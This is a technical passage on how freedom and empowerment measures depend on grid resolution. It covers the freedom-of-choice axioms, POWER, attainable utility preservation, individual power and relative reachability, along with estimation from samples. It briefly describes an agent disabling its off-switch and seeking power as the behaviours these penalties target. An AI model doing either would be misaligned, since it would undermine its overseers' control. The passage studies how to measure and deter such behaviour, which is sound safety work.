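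Michael Garnett objects that Carter's answer is ad hoc. Carter has not said what true quantity the measurement is supposed to approach as the cells get finer, and the only reason for keeping the cells finite is that the sum would otherwise fail. Huseynli replies by comparing two men. Jones is in a straitjacket and can move only his thumb, while Smith can do everything except move his broken thumb. Both have infinitely many possible movements, yet almost everyone would call Smith freer, and any grid fine enough to register thumb movements gives the same ranking. A cell the size of the Galaxy would make them equal, but nobody could have a good reason to use one. Huseynli concludes that manipulating the unit can hardly distort a comparison.

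That is true of Smith and Jones, because Smith's range of movement is much larger on any sensible scale, but it is not true in general. Cells of 10 centimetres and cells of 1 millimetre are both smaller than the sides of the 1-metre square, so an investigator interested in movements of that size could use either under Carter's rule. The line has more cells than the square on the 10-centimetre grid but fewer on the 1-millimetre grid.

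Garnett would base the unit on the agent's abilities. An ordinary person cannot be in Hyde Park for just a millisecond, since the quickest dash in and out takes perhaps three seconds, so Garnett counts whole plans of at least that length. Huseynli points out that Usain Bolt might need only two seconds, and that comparing the two people requires a common unit. A minimum length also does not make the number of plans finite, because a three-second visit can begin at any instant. Limited precision in timing would make it finite, just as noise limits the number of targets on a track.

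In an interview with Costella (*Grounding Equal Freedom*, 2021), Carter says that even on a grid he would aggregate over sets of options that a person could exercise together, rather than simply count. He also responds to Robert Sugden's argument that there is no value-neutral way to measure amounts of action. Carter accepts that the choice of metric may depend on an ethical outlook, as long as the definition itself contains no ethical terms. A definition in terms of physical space and time meets this requirement. In Jaynes's terms, Carter accepts that values may guide the choice of reference measure but does not want the measure to give extra weight to better options.

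### Axioms for counting and for volume

Economists have asked which rankings of option sets satisfy a few plausible conditions. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, prove that ranking sets by their number of options is the only ranking that satisfies three such axioms. The axioms are that all sets with a single option offer equal freedom, that two options offer more freedom than either one alone, and that adding the same new option to two sets does not change their order.

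A small case shows how the proof works. A person who can only drive is as free as one who can only take the bus. Adding the train to both means {car, train} ties with {bus, train}. A person who can only take the train is also as free as one who can only walk, so adding the bus to both means {bus, train} ties with {bus, walk}. Therefore {car, train} ties with {bus, walk}, and similar steps show that any two pairs tie. Adding one option at a time extends the argument to larger sets.

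This method always works with finite sets, so if we treat each grid cell as an option, the theorem applies and yields the cell count as the measure. But the third axiom ignores how similar the options are. *On compromising freedom of choice and subjective value* (Fayard, Pirlot and Tsoukiàs, 2025) compares ten routes for walking to work with a choice between one walking route and one cycling route. The first set has more options, but the second arguably offers more freedom. On a fine grid, almost all the options are near-duplicates of their neighbours, so the axiom becomes less plausible with every refinement.

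For continuous sets, *On ranking opportunity sets in economic environments* (Pattanaik and Xu, 2000) shows that different axioms lead to different kinds of ranking. *On ranking linear budget sets in terms of freedom of choice* (Xu, 2004) proves that three axioms imply ranking budget sets by volume. A budget set contains every combination of goods that a person can afford. If someone's income would buy at most a loaves or b apples, and both can be divided, the budget set is a triangle of area a·b/2. The first axiom, symmetry, ranks two budget sets equally if swapping the goods turns one into the other. The second, monotonicity, ranks a budget set above any smaller one inside it. The third, invariance of scaling effects, means that the ranking does not depend on the units used to measure each good.

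The case of two goods shows why. By symmetry, a budget of at most 2 loaves or 1 apple ties with one of at most 1 loaf or 2 apples. By the scaling axiom, the tie remains if all loaf quantities are multiplied by 2 and all apple quantities by 3, so a budget of at most 4 loaves or 3 apples ties with one of at most 2 loaves or 6 apples. Each of these budgets is a triangle with an area of 6. The same steps show that any two budgets of equal area tie, and monotonicity then ranks larger areas above smaller ones.

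Fayard and colleagues object to symmetry because people do not value every dimension equally. Instead of using plain volume, they weight each combination by a function of its value. In their example, options have scores on two dimensions of well-being, and the value v of an option is the sum of its scores. Set A contains only (10, 3). Set B contains eight options from (1, 8) to (8, 1), each with a sum of 9. Set C contains (2, 10) and (5, 5). The table gives the total weight of all combinations that are no better in either dimension than some option in the set. With constant weights, this total is the area.

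| Weight of a combination of value v | Set A | Set B | Set C | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 30 | 36 | 35 | B |
| √v | 74.03 | 83.95 | 83.55 | B |
| v | 195 | 204 | 210 | C |
| v² | 1,540 | 1,302 | 1,475.8 | A |

Each of the three sets ranks first under some weighting. The weights are a reference measure, and here they reflect value judgments. In the interview with Costella, Carter objects that weighting options by their value measures how good the options are and hides how much freedom a person has.

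### Budgets with a missing good

All the budgets in Xu's theorem contain the same goods. If a shop has no apples, the budget set of someone who can buy up to 4 loaves is a line segment, which has zero area. If we extend the three axioms to such cases, this person ranks below someone who can afford at most 1 loaf or 1 apple. By the result for triangles, the second person's budget ties with a budget that allows at most 4 loaves or a quarter of an apple. That budget contains everything the first person can buy and more, so it ranks higher by monotonicity. The same argument would work if the first person could buy a million loaves. Like cell counts on fine grids, the extended axioms rank budgets first by dimension and then by size.

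Vannucci and Savaglio (2009), in *On the Volume-Ranking of Opportunity Sets in Economic Environments*, extend the case for volume from triangles to finite unions of convex shapes, which include most sets that economists study. They rely on a theorem by Klain and Rota about scores that assign zero to every set of less than full dimension. They find that ranking freedom by volume is justified only under "quite unusual conditions", and suggest that this may explain why welfare economists have ignored it.

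Volume also ignores thin additions to a set that already has full dimension. Fayard and colleagues note that adding the option (2, 0) to a set containing only (1, 1) leaves the area unchanged, since the new combinations form a line segment. They accept this because they think a gain in freedom should count only if it opens up a region of some thickness. But a thin addition can be large. If the agent in the square state gains a 100-metre track leading out of the square, the area is still 1 square metre, but with noise 10 centimetres wide, the number of distinguishable targets rises from 100 to about 1,100.

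Miyagishima (2012), in *Ranking linear budget sets with different available goods*, treats missing goods as a separate problem. The paper adds axioms about freedom, only some of which refer to people's preferences, and derives two ranking rules from them. Kolm (2005), in *The Freedom Ordering of Budget Sets*, finds one and a half of Xu's three axioms debatable. Kolm replaces volume with distance in a chosen direction, which amounts to a fixed bundle of goods, and measures how far a person can go in that direction before the money runs out.

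This distance is always finite, but it depends on the bundle. Suppose one budget can buy at most 4 loaves or 3 apples, and a second can buy at most 2 loaves or 6 apples. If the bundle is one loaf and one apple, the first budget buys 1.71 bundles and the second buys 1.5. If the bundle is one loaf and three apples, the first buys 0.8 and the second buys 1, so the ranking reverses. Someone who cannot buy apples scores zero with either bundle, however many loaves they can afford.

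## Measures built on rewards and goals

Like Kolm's distance, attainable utility (the best expected reward an agent can get from a state) can stay finite regardless of the dimension of the reachable set. If the reward is fixed and varies continuously, the score converges as the grid gets finer. Difficulties arise when a measure combines many rewards or goals whose number grows with the number of cells.

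### One fixed reward

Suppose the square has corners at (0, 0) and (1, 1), and the line runs along its bottom edge from (0, 0) to (100, 0). The agent moves the marker once, without noise, and receives a reward of 1/(1 + r) if the marker stops r metres from a flag. If the flag is at (50, 0), the agent in the line state can get 1. The closest point the agent in the square state can reach is (1, 0), 49 metres away, so it can get only 0.02. If the flag is at (0.5, 1), the agent can get 1 in the square state and 0.5 in the line state.

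On a grid, the modeller can give each cell the reward at its centre. No point of a cell is more than 0.71ε from the centre, and moving the marker by d metres changes this reward by at most d. The score on the grid is therefore within 0.71ε of the true value. With cells 1 centimetre wide, the error is at most 0.007 in both states. Unlike mutual information, the score converges without noise.

When an agent acts many times in a row, small errors from the grid could add up. Saldi, Yüksel and Linder (2015), in *On the Asymptotic Optimality of Finite Approximations to Markov Decision Processes*, prove that the values still converge as the grid is refined, under fairly mild conditions. In a Markov decision process, the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action, and the agent receives a reward at each step. A reward t steps in the future counts β^t times as much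 as one now, where β is less than 1. The reward and the probability distribution of the next state must both vary continuously with the state and action. The states and the actions must each form a compact set, such as a bounded region that includes its edges.

The finite model assigns each state to its nearest grid point and averages the costs and transition probabilities over each cell. The average can use any weights, as long as every cell has some weight. As the grid is refined, the largest error in the value of any state goes to zero, and the best policy on the grid becomes nearly optimal in the original system.

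The discount keeps the errors under control. Planning one step ahead means adding the immediate cost to β times the estimated value of the next state, so an error in that estimate shrinks by a factor of β. If rounding adds an error of at most δ at each step, the total is at most

δ + βδ + β²δ + … = δ/(1 − β).

With β = 0.99, this is 100δ. The true value function is continuous, so it is almost constant within a small cell, and δ goes to zero as the cells shrink.

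A deterministic system meets these conditions if its next state varies continuously with the current state and action. For long-run average costs, Saldi and colleagues use stronger conditions that require noise. One is that, whatever the agent does, the next state always has some minimum chance of coming from a single fixed distribution.

If the reward is not continuous, the grid scores can converge to the wrong value. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 for stopping a marker exactly a third of a metre along a track, and 0 for stopping it anywhere else. An agent with perfect control can get 1. But a single point has no length, so the average reward in every cell is zero, and the score is zero on every grid.

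### Attainable utility preservation

Turner and colleagues use attainable utility to penalise an agent for side effects. In *Conservative Agency*, the designer supplies a finite list of auxiliary rewards R₁, …, R_n, which need not include the one the designer really wants. The penalty for action a in state s is

Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|,

where Qᵢ is the best expected total of reward Rᵢ after the given action, and ∅ means doing nothing. Gains count as well as losses, because an agent that disables its off-switch becomes better able to pursue most rewards.

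If the auxiliary rewards are fixed continuous functions and the system satisfies the conditions above, each Qᵢ converges, and so does the penalty. Turner and colleagues also divide the penalty by the sum of the values Qᵢ(s, ∅), and the ratio converges if this sum has a positive limit. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) lists three limitations of the method: it requires an optimal value function for every auxiliary reward, gives no principled way to set the penalty's strength, and does not guarantee a limit on how often violations occur. A designer can also choose a bad list of rewards, but refining the grid does not add rewards to the list.

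In their experiments, however, Turner and colleagues drew a separate random number between 0 and 1 for every state of a small grid world to make each auxiliary reward, instead of using fixed continuous rewards. They used 30 such rewards by default, and five were enough to prevent the side effect in one test world. On a finer grid, the same procedure would draw new numbers for the new cells, so the rewards would not approach any continuous reward.

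### Independent random rewards

The same issue affects POWER, the measure that Turner and colleagues define in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V_R(s) − R(s)].

Here E is the average over randomly drawn reward functions R, V_R(s) is the highest expected discounted total reward starting from state s, R(s) is the reward for that starting state, and γ is the discount factor. The fraction in front keeps the score bounded as γ approaches 1.

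Suppose the agent can move the marker to any of N cells, where it then stays forever. POWER equals the average of the largest of the N rewards. If the rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the largest is below x with probability x^N, so its average is

1 − ∫₀¹ x^N dx = N/(N + 1).

Turner and colleagues use the first two values, 1/2 for one option and 2/3 for two, in an example. In the running example, N is 100/ε for the line and 1/ε² for the square.

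| Cell size ε (metres) | POWER of the line state | POWER of the square state |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9901 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.9990 | 0.9901 |
| 0.01 | 0.9999 | 0.9999 |
| 0.001 | 0.99999 | 0.999999 |

Both scores have a continuum limit, but the limit is 1 for any reachable set with infinitely many points, including a line a thousandth of a millimetre long. On every grid, the ranking matches the ranking by cell count, which reverses at 1 centimetre. A penalty based on such rewards would also shrink as the grid is refined. On a fine grid, an agent that gave up half of the square would lose almost nothing, because one of the remaining cells would almost certainly have a reward close to 1.

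With noise, both scores tend to 1/2 as the cells shrink, which is a different limit but equally uninformative. If the outcome is spread evenly over n cells, the expected reward for a target is the average of n random numbers, which has a standard deviation of 0.29/√n. For w = 0.1 metres and cells 1 millimetre wide, n is 100 on the line and 10,000 in the square. The best target then has an expected reward of at most 0.64 on average in the line state and 0.52 in the square state.

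If the rewards can be arbitrarily large, the score may have no limit. Turner and colleagues require rewards to lie within a bounded range, which excludes Gaussian ones. Suppose we use them anyway, with mean 0 and variance 1, and write M for the largest of N. For any t greater than zero,

e^(t·E[M]) ≤ E[e^(tM)] ≤ N·e^(t²/2).

The first inequality holds because the exponential function curves upwards, and the second because e^(tM) is no larger than the sum of the N separate exponentials, each of which averages e^(t²/2). Taking logarithms gives E[M] ≤ (ln N)/t + t/2. The best choice of t is √(2 ln N), which gives

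E[M] ≤ √(2 ln N).

For large N, the ratio of the average to this bound is close to 1. The average is 3.85 for 10,000 cells, where the bound is 4.29, and 4.86 for a million cells, where the bound is 5.26. The score therefore grows without limit, but very slowly. Differences in size affect the score less as the cells get smaller. A 100-metre line scores 0.26 higher than a 50-metre line with cells 1 metre wide and 0.15 higher with cells 1 millimetre wide, and the difference tends to zero.

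### Scaling the variance

Ji and colleagues give each state s a Gaussian reward with variance 1/b(s), where b(s) is the state's share of a baseline distribution. With N equally weighted states, each reward therefore has variance N.

Their example has two states, each with a share of 1/2, so the rewards have variance 2. A skill that leads to the first state with probability p₁ and to the second with probability p₂ has an expected reward with variance 2p₁² + 2p₂². Now split each state into two equal halves. The four rewards have variance 4, and the skill's probabilities become p₁/2, p₁/2, p₂/2 and p₂/2. The variance of the expected reward is

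4·(p₁²/4 + p₁²/4 + p₂²/4 + p₂²/4) = 2p₁² + 2p₂²,

the same as before. If every reward had kept a variance of 1, the split would have halved the variance of the expected reward.

This depends on the skill being equally likely to end in either half. If the agent can choose the half, the probabilities become p₁, 0, p₂ and 0, and the variance doubles to 4p₁² + 4p₂². The scaling therefore offsets the effect of refinement only when noise spreads the outcomes over the new cells.

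The noise must also act in every direction in which the cells subdivide. Suppose the baseline gives equal weight to every part of a 100-metre by 1-metre rectangle containing both the line and the square. The rectangle has 100/ε² cells, so each reward has variance 100/ε². The table gives the standard deviation of the expected reward for a single target when w = 0.1 metres.

| Cell size ε (metres) | No noise | Noise along one axis | Noise along both axes |
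|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.01 | 1,000 | 316 | 100 |
| 0.001 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 |

In the running example, the line state has noise only along the line, so its rewards keep growing, while the square state's rewards do not. If gusts also pushed the marker sideways, both states would have finite scores in the limit.

Ji and colleagues use the scaled rewards to connect empowerment with the ability to adapt. An agent has a set of skills, learns the reward and picks the skill with the highest expected reward. The average reward it gets, J, satisfies

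J ≥ I/(c√(2π)),

where I is the mutual information between skill and outcome, measured with natural logarithms, and c is about 0.8. In bits, J is at least about 0.34 times the mutual information. The theorem holds for any set of skills in a system with finitely many states.

The proof has two steps. First, for any reward, the best skill does at least as well as the better of a given skill and a random choice of skill. Both have Gaussian rewards with mean zero, so the average reward of the better one is proportional to the standard deviation of the difference between their rewards. That standard deviation is large when the given skill leads to outcomes that are unusual for the whole set of skills. The second step uses the inequality ln(1 + x) ≤ c√x to show that mutual information can be large only if such differences are large.

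The bound becomes looser as the number of outcomes grows. If an agent can reach any of 100 states with certainty, the lower bound on its average reward is 2.3, while the true average is 25. With 10,000 states, the bound is 4.6 and the true average is 385.

An agent with a higher bound can also get a lower reward. In one of Ji and colleagues' examples, an agent can reach either of two targets with certainty, which gives 1 bit. Another agent has three targets and hits the chosen one with probability 23/30, which gives only 0.57 bits, but its average reward is higher, at 0.95 against 0.80. This reversal depends on giving each agent its own baseline, so the rewards have variance 2 for the first and 3 for the second. If the five targets belonged to one system, all the rewards would have variance 5, and the first agent would lead by 1.26 to 1.23. Raising the second agent's accuracy to 80 per cent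 would restore the reversal, giving it an average reward of 1.32 with 0.66 bits.

### Smooth random rewards

Independent rewards for neighbouring cells are unrealistic when the cells are tiny. Someone who wants a cup at one spot on a table would hardly mind if it were a millimetre to the left. A more natural choice is a random reward function that varies continuously, so that nearby outcomes have similar rewards.

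Each such function is a fixed continuous reward once we have drawn it, so its best value converges as the grid is refined. The average over all draws converges too, if the average of the best value is finite. For Gaussian random functions with mean zero, we can check this with a bound due to the mathematician Richard Dudley:

E[sup R] ≤ K·∫₀^∞ √(ln N(u)) du.

Here K is a constant and sup R is the highest reward in the reachable set. N(u) is the number of groups needed to cover the set so that each outcome's reward typically differs by at most u from the reward at the centre of its group.

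One way to understand the bound is to find the best outcome in stages, choosing first a large region, then a smaller one inside it, and so on. Having more regions to choose from at each stage tends to raise the expected maximum, but the differences between rewards shrink as the regions become smaller. If these differences halve at each stage while the logarithm of the number of regions grows by a fixed amount, the gain at stage k is roughly proportional to 2^(−k)·√k, and the sum of the gains is finite.

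Let ℓ be the correlation length, the distance over which the reward changes substantially. For a smooth reward and a small u, each group can be about uℓ wide, so N(u) is roughly V/(uℓ)^d. Then ln N(u) grows only like d·ln(1/u) as u goes to zero, and the integral of √(ln(1/u)) from 0 to 1 is finite (about 0.89). With independent rewards, neighbouring cells differ as much as distant ones, so N(u) equals N, the full number of cells, until u is quite large. The bound then grows like √(ln N) as the grid is refined.

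A simple case shows how the correlation length affects the ranking. The reward at each corner of a square lattice with spacing ℓ is an independent Gaussian value with variance 1, and rewards between corners are interpolated. Each interpolated reward is a weighted average of the values at the four corners of its lattice square, so the best reward in the line or the square is always at a lattice corner. The line contains 100/ℓ + 1 corners and the square contains (1/ℓ + 1)².

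| Lattice spacing ℓ (metres) | Average best reward, line state | Average best reward, square state |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.24 | 2.58 |
| 0.01 | 3.85 | 3.86 |
| 0.001 | 4.38 | 4.86 |

These are continuum limits, so a finer outcome grid doesn't change them. The ranking flips at a spacing of about 1 centimetre, just as the count's ranking does at that cell size. The modeller now has to choose a correlation length instead of a cell size, by deciding how far the marker must move before a typical person would care.

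Turner and colleagues acknowledge that POWER depends on the distribution of rewards. A distribution that rewards only being in a dead end gives that dead end the highest possible score. Smoothness is a milder assumption, but it still implies that an agent has little to gain from choosing its outcome if it can only move the marker within a region much smaller than ℓ, even if it moves with perfect precision and its empowerment is infinite.

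### Individual power with fixed goals

Heitzig and Potham's goal-based measure, individual power, is

I = log₂ Σ_g C(g)^ζ,

where C(g) is the discounted probability that the person attains goal g on trying, and ζ is a parameter. Discounting every goal equally does not change the ranking, so we can ignore it for a single move.

Their axioms require ζ to be greater than 1 to reflect a preference for reliability. A person who can choose between two certain outcomes should have more power than one who can choose only between two coin tosses. They recommend ζ = 2, partly because of the case where a person has no influence over which of k equally likely goals comes about. The score is then (1 − ζ)·log₂ k, which for ζ = 2 is −log₂ k, the negative of the score of someone who can choose freely among the k goals.

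If the list of goals is fixed, the score ordinarily converges as the grid is refined. Suppose the goals are to leave the marker in the first 10 metres of the line, the next 10 metres, and so on up to 100. The agent in the line state can attain all ten with certainty, so it scores log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, on every fine grid. If we extend each stretch sideways to cover the square, the square falls only within the first stretch, so the agent in the square state can attain one goal and scores 0 bits.

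A goal of this kind is a reward that jumps from 0 to 1 at the edge of a region, so the theorem for continuous rewards does not apply directly. With noise, the score usually still converges, because the grid introduces errors only in cells that straddle an edge, and if the outcome has a probability density, the chance of landing in those cells goes to zero as the grid is refined. Without noise, a person whose reach ends exactly at the edge of a goal region might appear able to attain the goal on one grid but not on another.

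The ranking still depends on the list of goals. If the goals are instead to place the marker in each quarter of the square, the square state scores 2 bits, while the line state scores 1 because the line touches only the two lower quarters. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that a designer could distort the score by listing some goals in many variations and others in only one. One remedy they consider is to make every possible state a goal.

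### Every cell as a goal

On a grid, this remedy turns every cell into a goal. Suppose noise spreads the outcome evenly over a width w, and the cells are narrower than that. By aiming so that the spread covers a given cell, the agent can hit it with probability ε/w on the line, and (ε/w)² in the square. With V for the size of the set and d for its dimension, there are V/ε^d cells, so

I = log₂[(V/ε^d)·(ε/w)^(dζ)] = log₂(V/w^d) − (ζ − 1)·d·log₂(w/ε).

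If ζ = 1, the last term vanishes and the score does not depend on ε. If ζ is greater than 1, the score falls without limit as the grid gets finer. The table gives the scores in bits for w = 0.1 metres.

| Cell size ε (metres) | Line, ζ = 1 | Square, ζ = 1 | Line, ζ = 2 | Square, ζ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.97 | 6.64 | 9.97 | 6.64 |
| 0.01 | 9.97 | 6.64 | 6.64 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 9.97 | 6.64 | 3.32 | −6.64 |

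With ζ = 1, the scores equal the capacities of the two states. This agrees with Heitzig and Potham's proof that, for a single choice by a perfectly rational person, individual power with ζ = 1 is never below empowerment. Individual power can be slightly higher. For example, if w = 0.3 metres, which does not divide the square's side evenly, each coordinate of the square contributes 1.74 bits of individual power and 1.72 bits of capacity.

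For larger ζ, they prove that individual power is never below the largest possible value of

I(A;S) − (ζ − 1)·H(S|A),

where the second term penalises outcomes that remain uncertain once the action is known. In the running example, the two are equal. The penalty subtracts H(S|A) a second time, and nothing is left to cancel its growth.

The measure can lose a bit even when the system stays the same. Suppose pressing a button always leaves a marker somewhere in a 10-centimetre interval. If this interval is a single goal, it contributes 1 to the sum. If the modeller divides it into two 5-centimetre goals, each with probability 1/2, they contribute 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2 when ζ = 2. Only ζ = 1 leaves the sum unchanged, but the preference for reliability rules that value out.

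With ζ = 2, fine grids rank states with fewer noisy dimensions higher, the opposite of cell counts. If w = 1 millimetre, the square has the higher capacity and, when the cells are 1 millimetre wide, more individual power. But each halving of cell width then lowers the square's score by 2 bits and the line's by 1, so the line overtakes the square at ε = 100·w², or 0.1 millimetres. If noise also pushed the marker sideways off the line, both scores would fall at the same rate and their difference would converge.

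The score in the table can be negative only because the starting state is left out of the goals. Heitzig and Potham normally require every state to belong to some goal, so the person has always attained at least one, and individual power cannot be negative. If we add the starting state as a goal, the scores for ζ = 2 at ε = 0.001 become log₂(1 + 10) = 3.46 bits for the line and log₂(1 + 0.01) = 0.01 bits for the square. Both scores then go to zero in the continuum limit, as does the score for any bounded set whose noise has a bounded density.

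Ruiz-Serra and colleagues drop the requirement about the starting state and allow ζ = 1. They use Fano's inequality, a standard result about errors in guessing, to turn individual power into a lower limit on how much an observer learns about the person's goal. This limit also depends on the grid. If all the cells on the line are equally likely goals and w = 0.1 metres, the limit is 9.97 bits at ε = 0.1, 0.86 bits at ε = 0.01 and 0.09 bits at ε = 0.001. But individual power with ζ = 1 is 9.97 bits on all three grids, and an observer of someone who aims at well-separated targets could still learn 9.97 bits.

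Human error creates a further dependence on the grid. Heitzig and Potham model a person who faces k options and picks the right one with probability

e^β/(e^β + k − 1),

where a larger β means fewer mistakes. They use this model to show that an AI system maximising individual power would avoid overwhelming people with choices. The best number of options is about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1), which is 147 for β = 5 and ζ = 2. But if every cell is an option, refining the grid makes the person worse at choosing, even without any noise in the world.

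| Cell size ε (metres) | Line state (bits) | Square state (bits) | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.17 | 0 | Line |
| 0.1 | 4.06 | 5.17 | Square |
| 0.01 | 1.10 | 1.10 | Equal |
| 0.001 | −2.19 | −5.51 | Line |

These scores use β = 5 and ζ = 2. The line first loses its lead because the square comes closer to the best number of options, then regains it because the square has even more cells than the line. With ζ = 1, both scores would approach β·log₂ e, or 7.21 bits, without falling. A better model would base mistakes on how accurately people can aim or how many alternatives they notice, neither of which changes when a modeller refines the grid. Heitzig and Potham list the granularity of the world model and the choice of goals among the things that could go wrong in such a system.

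### Relative reachability

Krakovna and colleagues' penalty for side effects, relative reachability, also treats every state as a target. It is the average loss of reachability in the current state x compared with the baseline state x′:

(1/|S|)·Σ_y max(R(x′; y) − R(x; y), 0).

Here |S| is the number of states. The reachability R(x; y) is the largest attainable average of γ^n, where n is the number of steps taken to reach y. With γ = 1, it is the highest possible probability of ever reaching y. Krakovna and colleagues note that relative reachability is closely related to attainable utility with one reward function for each state, equal to 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere.

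Without noise and with γ = 1, the average approaches a fraction of volume as the grid is refined. If a robot on a floor of 100 square metres shuts itself out of 20 of them, the penalty tends to 0.2. If the robot can move only along a 100-metre track on that floor and gets stuck in one place, it loses nearly all its freedom, but the penalty tends to zero because the track occupies only a fraction ε of the cells when they are ε metres wide. With cells 1 centimetre wide, the penalty is about 0.01.

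The effect is stronger when an accident adds coordinates to the state. If orientation is ignored, an intact vase has three coordinates and a vase broken into two pieces has six. In a room of 300 cubic metres divided into cells 10 centimetres wide, the intact vase has 300,000 possible positions and the two pieces together have 90 billion. A robot that breaks the vase can no longer reach any state with an intact one, but these make up only about three millionths of all states. Each halving of the cell width makes the penalty roughly eight times smaller. On a fine enough grid, the penalty would be almost zero for the kind of accident that relative reachability is meant to prevent. A designer could avoid this by giving intact and broken vases fixed shares of the total weight, which means choosing a reference measure.

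With noise, the reachability of each cell can also go to zero. Ji and colleagues point out that hitting one exact state in a continuous system has probability zero, so the time taken to hit it is not well defined. On a grid, suppose the agent tries once per step to place the marker in a particular cell on the line, and each attempt succeeds with probability q = ε/w. The reachability is

R = γq/(1 − γ(1 − q)).

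With w = 0.1 metres and γ = 0.996, this is 0.71 for cells 1 millimetre wide, 0.20 for cells 0.1 millimetres wide and 0.02 for cells 0.01 millimetres wide. Since no loss can exceed the initial reachability, the penalty for any change on the line tends to zero as the cells shrink.

If γ = 1 and the agent can keep trying forever, it eventually hits any cell, however small, so the reachability is 1 on every grid. But the probability of ever hitting an exact point is zero, because each of the infinitely many attempts has zero probability of hitting it. The grid scores therefore converge to 1, while the same formula applied directly to the continuous system gives 0.

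Both problems disappear if an outcome counts as reached when the marker comes within a fixed distance of it, such as 5 centimetres. With noise of width 0.1 metres, an agent that aims at a point on the line then succeeds every time, unless the point is within 5 centimetres of an end. The average over all points of the line has a continuum limit, but the designer must choose the distance. Widening the targets does not help with the vase, because states with an intact vase still occupy a vanishing share of the cells.

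## Estimating the limit from samples

The scores so far came from formulas. Most real systems and many simulations have no convenient formula, so the modeller has to try actions, record the outcomes and estimate the score from them. The modeller can look for a continuum limit by repeating the estimate on finer and finer grids, but with too few samples, a score that grows without bound can seem to level off.

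### The refinement test

The modeller calculates the score in bits on a grid with cell size ε, then repeatedly halves ε and recalculates the score. On a plot of the score against log₂(1/ε), the slope is the number of bits gained per halving. A steady positive slope gives a dimension, which is the box dimension if the score is the logarithm of the cell count and the information dimension if the score is the entropy of the outcome. A flat line suggests a continuum limit.

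Even with exact scores, the result holds only for the cell sizes tested. In the line state with noise of width 0.1 metres, a modeller who stopped refining when the cells were that wide would report a dimension of 1 and miss the limit. A modeller could also infer a limit that doesn't exist. If the wind drops on one attempt in a hundred, the slope is 0.01, which looks flat on a plot. The score also looks flat if the modeller uses a finite list of actions when the agent can choose from a continuum.

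### A ceiling set by the sample size

The simplest estimate of an entropy, called the plug-in estimate, replaces each cell's probability with the fraction of samples that landed in it. Since n samples can occupy at most n cells, this estimate cannot exceed log₂ n, however large the true entropy is.

Suppose there is no wind, the agent chooses its targets evenly, and the modeller records 10,000 outcomes in each state. The ceiling is then log₂ 10,000, or 13.29 bits. The table compares the true entropy with the average estimate.

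| Cell size ε (metres) | Line: true | Line: estimated | Square: true | Square: estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.97 | 9.89 | 6.64 | 6.64 |
| 0.01 | 13.29 | 12.46 | 13.29 | 12.46 |
| 0.001 | 16.61 | 13.19 | 19.93 | 13.28 |
| 0.0001 | 19.93 | 13.28 | 26.58 | 13.29 |

With cells 1 millimetre wide, the square has a million cells, and only about 50 pairs of samples share one. Almost every sample has a cell to itself, so the estimate is close to its ceiling and more than 6 bits too low. The square's estimated score seems to level off, although its true slope is 2 throughout. Its lead in the comparison between the states also shrinks, from 3.32 bits to 0.09 at this cell size.

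The plateau is not a real limit, because it depends on the number of samples. With 20,000 samples, it rises by 1 bit to 14.29.

Nothnagel and Geiger (2026), in *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, demonstrated the ceiling with random strings of D binary digits, whose true entropy grows in proportion to D. With 1,000 samples, the estimated entropy began to fall below the true value at seven or eight digits, then flattened out near log₂ 1,000, or 9.97 bits. Drawing on a result from statistics, they say that reliable estimates need a number of samples at least of the order of k²/(log k)², where k is the number of possible values. They judge 10,000 samples to be enough for about 1,000 values.

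With 1,000 values, the cells are 10 centimetres wide for the line state and about 3 centimetres wide for the square state. The ranking flips when cells are 1 centimetre wide, and at that width the condition requires about 570,000 samples (with logarithms to base 2).

### Information that appears by chance

An estimate of mutual information has the same ceiling, but it tends to be too high. The plug-in version is

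Î(A;S) = Ĥ(A) + Ĥ(S) − Ĥ(A,S),

where the hats mark estimates. On a fine enough grid, every sample has its own action cell and its own outcome cell. All three entropies are then log₂ n, and so is the estimated mutual information, even if the action has no effect on the outcome.

The excess appears well before the grid is that fine. *Spatial-Molecular Information Analysis Based on Histopathological Geometry* (2026) gives an example from tissue samples. Suppose 18 per cent of cells in the tissue carry a marker, whatever their distance from a boundary. A finite sample might have 15 per cent at one distance and 21 per cent at another, and the formula counts this chance variation as information about distance.

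The storm that carries the marker to a random point of the square is an extreme case, because the true mutual information is zero. If the modeller records 10,000 pairs of target and outcome, the average estimate is 0.81 bits with cells 10 centimetres wide, 11.63 bits with 1-centimetre cells and 13.27 bits with 1-millimetre cells. With either of the two smaller cell sizes, an agent with no control would therefore seem to have more power than the agent in the line state with noise of width 0.1 metres, whose capacity is 9.97 bits.

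Trying each action many times does not necessarily help. If the agent has only 100 targets and tries each 100 times in the storm, nearly all the outcomes still fall in different 1-millimetre cells. Almost every occupied cell in the record therefore contains outcomes from only one target, so the estimate is 6.63 bits, close to the maximum of log₂ 100.

The modeller can check an estimate by shuffling the record, so that each outcome is paired with an action from another attempt. Any information that remains is an artefact of the sample size, n. In some settings the size of this artefact can be calculated, and *Spurious Information in Large Markets* (2026) tabulates it for two independent groups of p and r variables. The artefact is roughly proportional to p·r/n when both groups are small, and grows much faster once p + r is no longer small compared with n. The modeller can subtract the tabulated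 value from the estimate.

Text makes the problem worse because a system can describe one situation in many ways. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, measured the mutual information between the actions language models actually chose and later states of simple games. Counting each distinct description as a separate state gave a typical error of 0.44 bits in a disc-moving puzzle, where the average score in one of their tests was only about 0.3 bits. They cut the error to 0.13 bits by training a neural network to give similar descriptions similar numerical codes.

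Neural estimators also have ceilings. Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025), in *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data*, tested InfoNCE, a common estimator that learns to pick out each sample's true partner from a batch. With batches of 128, its estimates levelled off near log₂ 128, or 7 bits, when the true value was 8 bits. More data does not raise this ceiling, so the modeller has to vary the batch size as well as the sample size.

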